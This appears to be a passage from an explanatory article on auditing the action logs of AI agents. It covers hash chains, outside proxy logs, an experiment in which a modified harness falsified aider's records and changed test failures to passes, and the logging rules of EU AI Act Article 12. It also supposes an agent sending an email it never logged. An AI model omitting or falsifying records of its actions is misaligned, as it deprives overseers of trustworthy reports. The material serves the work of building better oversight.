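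The claim that every refund was approved is much easier to disprove than to prove. One refund that appears in the payment provider's list but not in a complete record of approvals is enough to disprove it, even if half of the other records are missing.

An independent record doesn't always show whether a log is missing an entry. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The operator can avoid this ambiguity by giving the agent an account that nobody else can use.

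The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Zhao accepts a gateway's log as good evidence if every relevant action must pass through the gateway and the audited team doesn't control it. If the team that runs our support agent also runs the gateway, the log is one more of that team's own records. The log can support the claim if the payment provider issues the tokens and keeps the records.

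A log can't prove that it is complete. An auditor of Tallam's design could rule out the second version of March by inspecting the gateway, the keys and the network rules, but the evidence would then come from the inspection rather than the log. It would also apply only while the configuration stays the same.

Zhao's standard is also stricter than many operators need. It doesn't include sampling or a threshold for how large an error must be to matter, both of which are normal in financial audits. If the shop sends 3,000 test calls through the gateway and finds all of them in the log, accidental losses probably affect no more than about 0.1% of similar calls. The test provides no evidence about deliberate omissions, because somebody who wanted to hide a refund would still log the test calls.

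### The 28 falsified records

Zhao cites an experiment from Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They studied the records kept by an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and makes tool calls for the model. They added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding assistant, and made its harness falsify the record as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

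Dai and colleagues also kept a log outside the harness. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and other software recorded each process that started and each file that changed. Comparing this log with the harness's record in both directions exposed all 28 falsehoods.

The hash chain was bound to score zero, because the harness falsified each entry before sealing it. This result illustrates Zhao's argument more than it tests it, although the harness also invented entries, which Zhao's proof assumes nobody does. The outside log's perfect score is more informative, but the test was easy because the researchers knew exactly what they had falsified. They also used only one harness on 14 short tasks, with a single exchange between harness and model in each run.

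They also ran harder tests, in which they altered one item in a copy of each finished record:

| Test | Falsified records detected | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifies its record while running | 28 of 28 | Not reported |
| Records from a second model, in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exceptions added later |
| Records from a third model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

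The third test is the most convincing because the researchers couldn't adjust the rules after seeing the records. But an outside checkpoint would have exposed these later alterations too, so only the first test shows the advantage of an outside log over a sealed one.

The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With the third model, the harness rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, so this fault left no actions out of the records. But a gateway with the same fault would fail to record denied calls, which are among the more useful signs of an attack.

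Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an outside log. Dai and colleagues used two language models to judge whether aider's records were faithful. The first flagged seven of the 14 records with a missing reply and five of 13 faithful ones. The second flagged eight of the 14 with a missing reply but 11 of 14 faithful ones. Three people also read each of a separate set of 115 altered records, and at least two of the three noticed the alteration in 37% of them.

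An outside log can also be wrong, depending on where it gets its information. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed any failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record. The copy of the model's traffic therefore showed the false pass too. The log of processes revealed the failure in all 11 runs that had one, because it had stored the test program's exit code. If somebody tampered with our refund tool's replies, a log of what the model received would be just as misleading, and the shop would need the payment provider's own record.

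The outside log, much like Tallam's design, relies on the assumption that nothing can go around it. For the runs with the third model, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their proxy. They also had to trust whoever ran the proxy, so they checked the outside log against the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from those runs, and the two matched exactly.

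Few operators have anything like this. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another company gave the same result.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's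 *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

Our support agent is probably not a high-risk system, but an agent that screens the shop's job applicants probably would be.

Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require hash chains or other cryptographic protection either. So a company could presumably meet the recording requirement with a log that its own gateway writes and still be unable to show that the log is complete. Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a community post that doesn't represent the European Commission's view, argues that the harder test is whether outsiders can trust a log without trusting the company that kept it.

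Technical standards could fill this gap, but Zhao finds similar weaknesses in a September 2026 draft on identity for AI agents. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields don't include details such as an email's recipient. Zhao proposes that, under such standards, each operator should name a second, independent writer of records for every type of consequential action and regularly compare the two records. For our shop, the second writer could be the payment provider for refunds and a mail gateway run by another team for emails.
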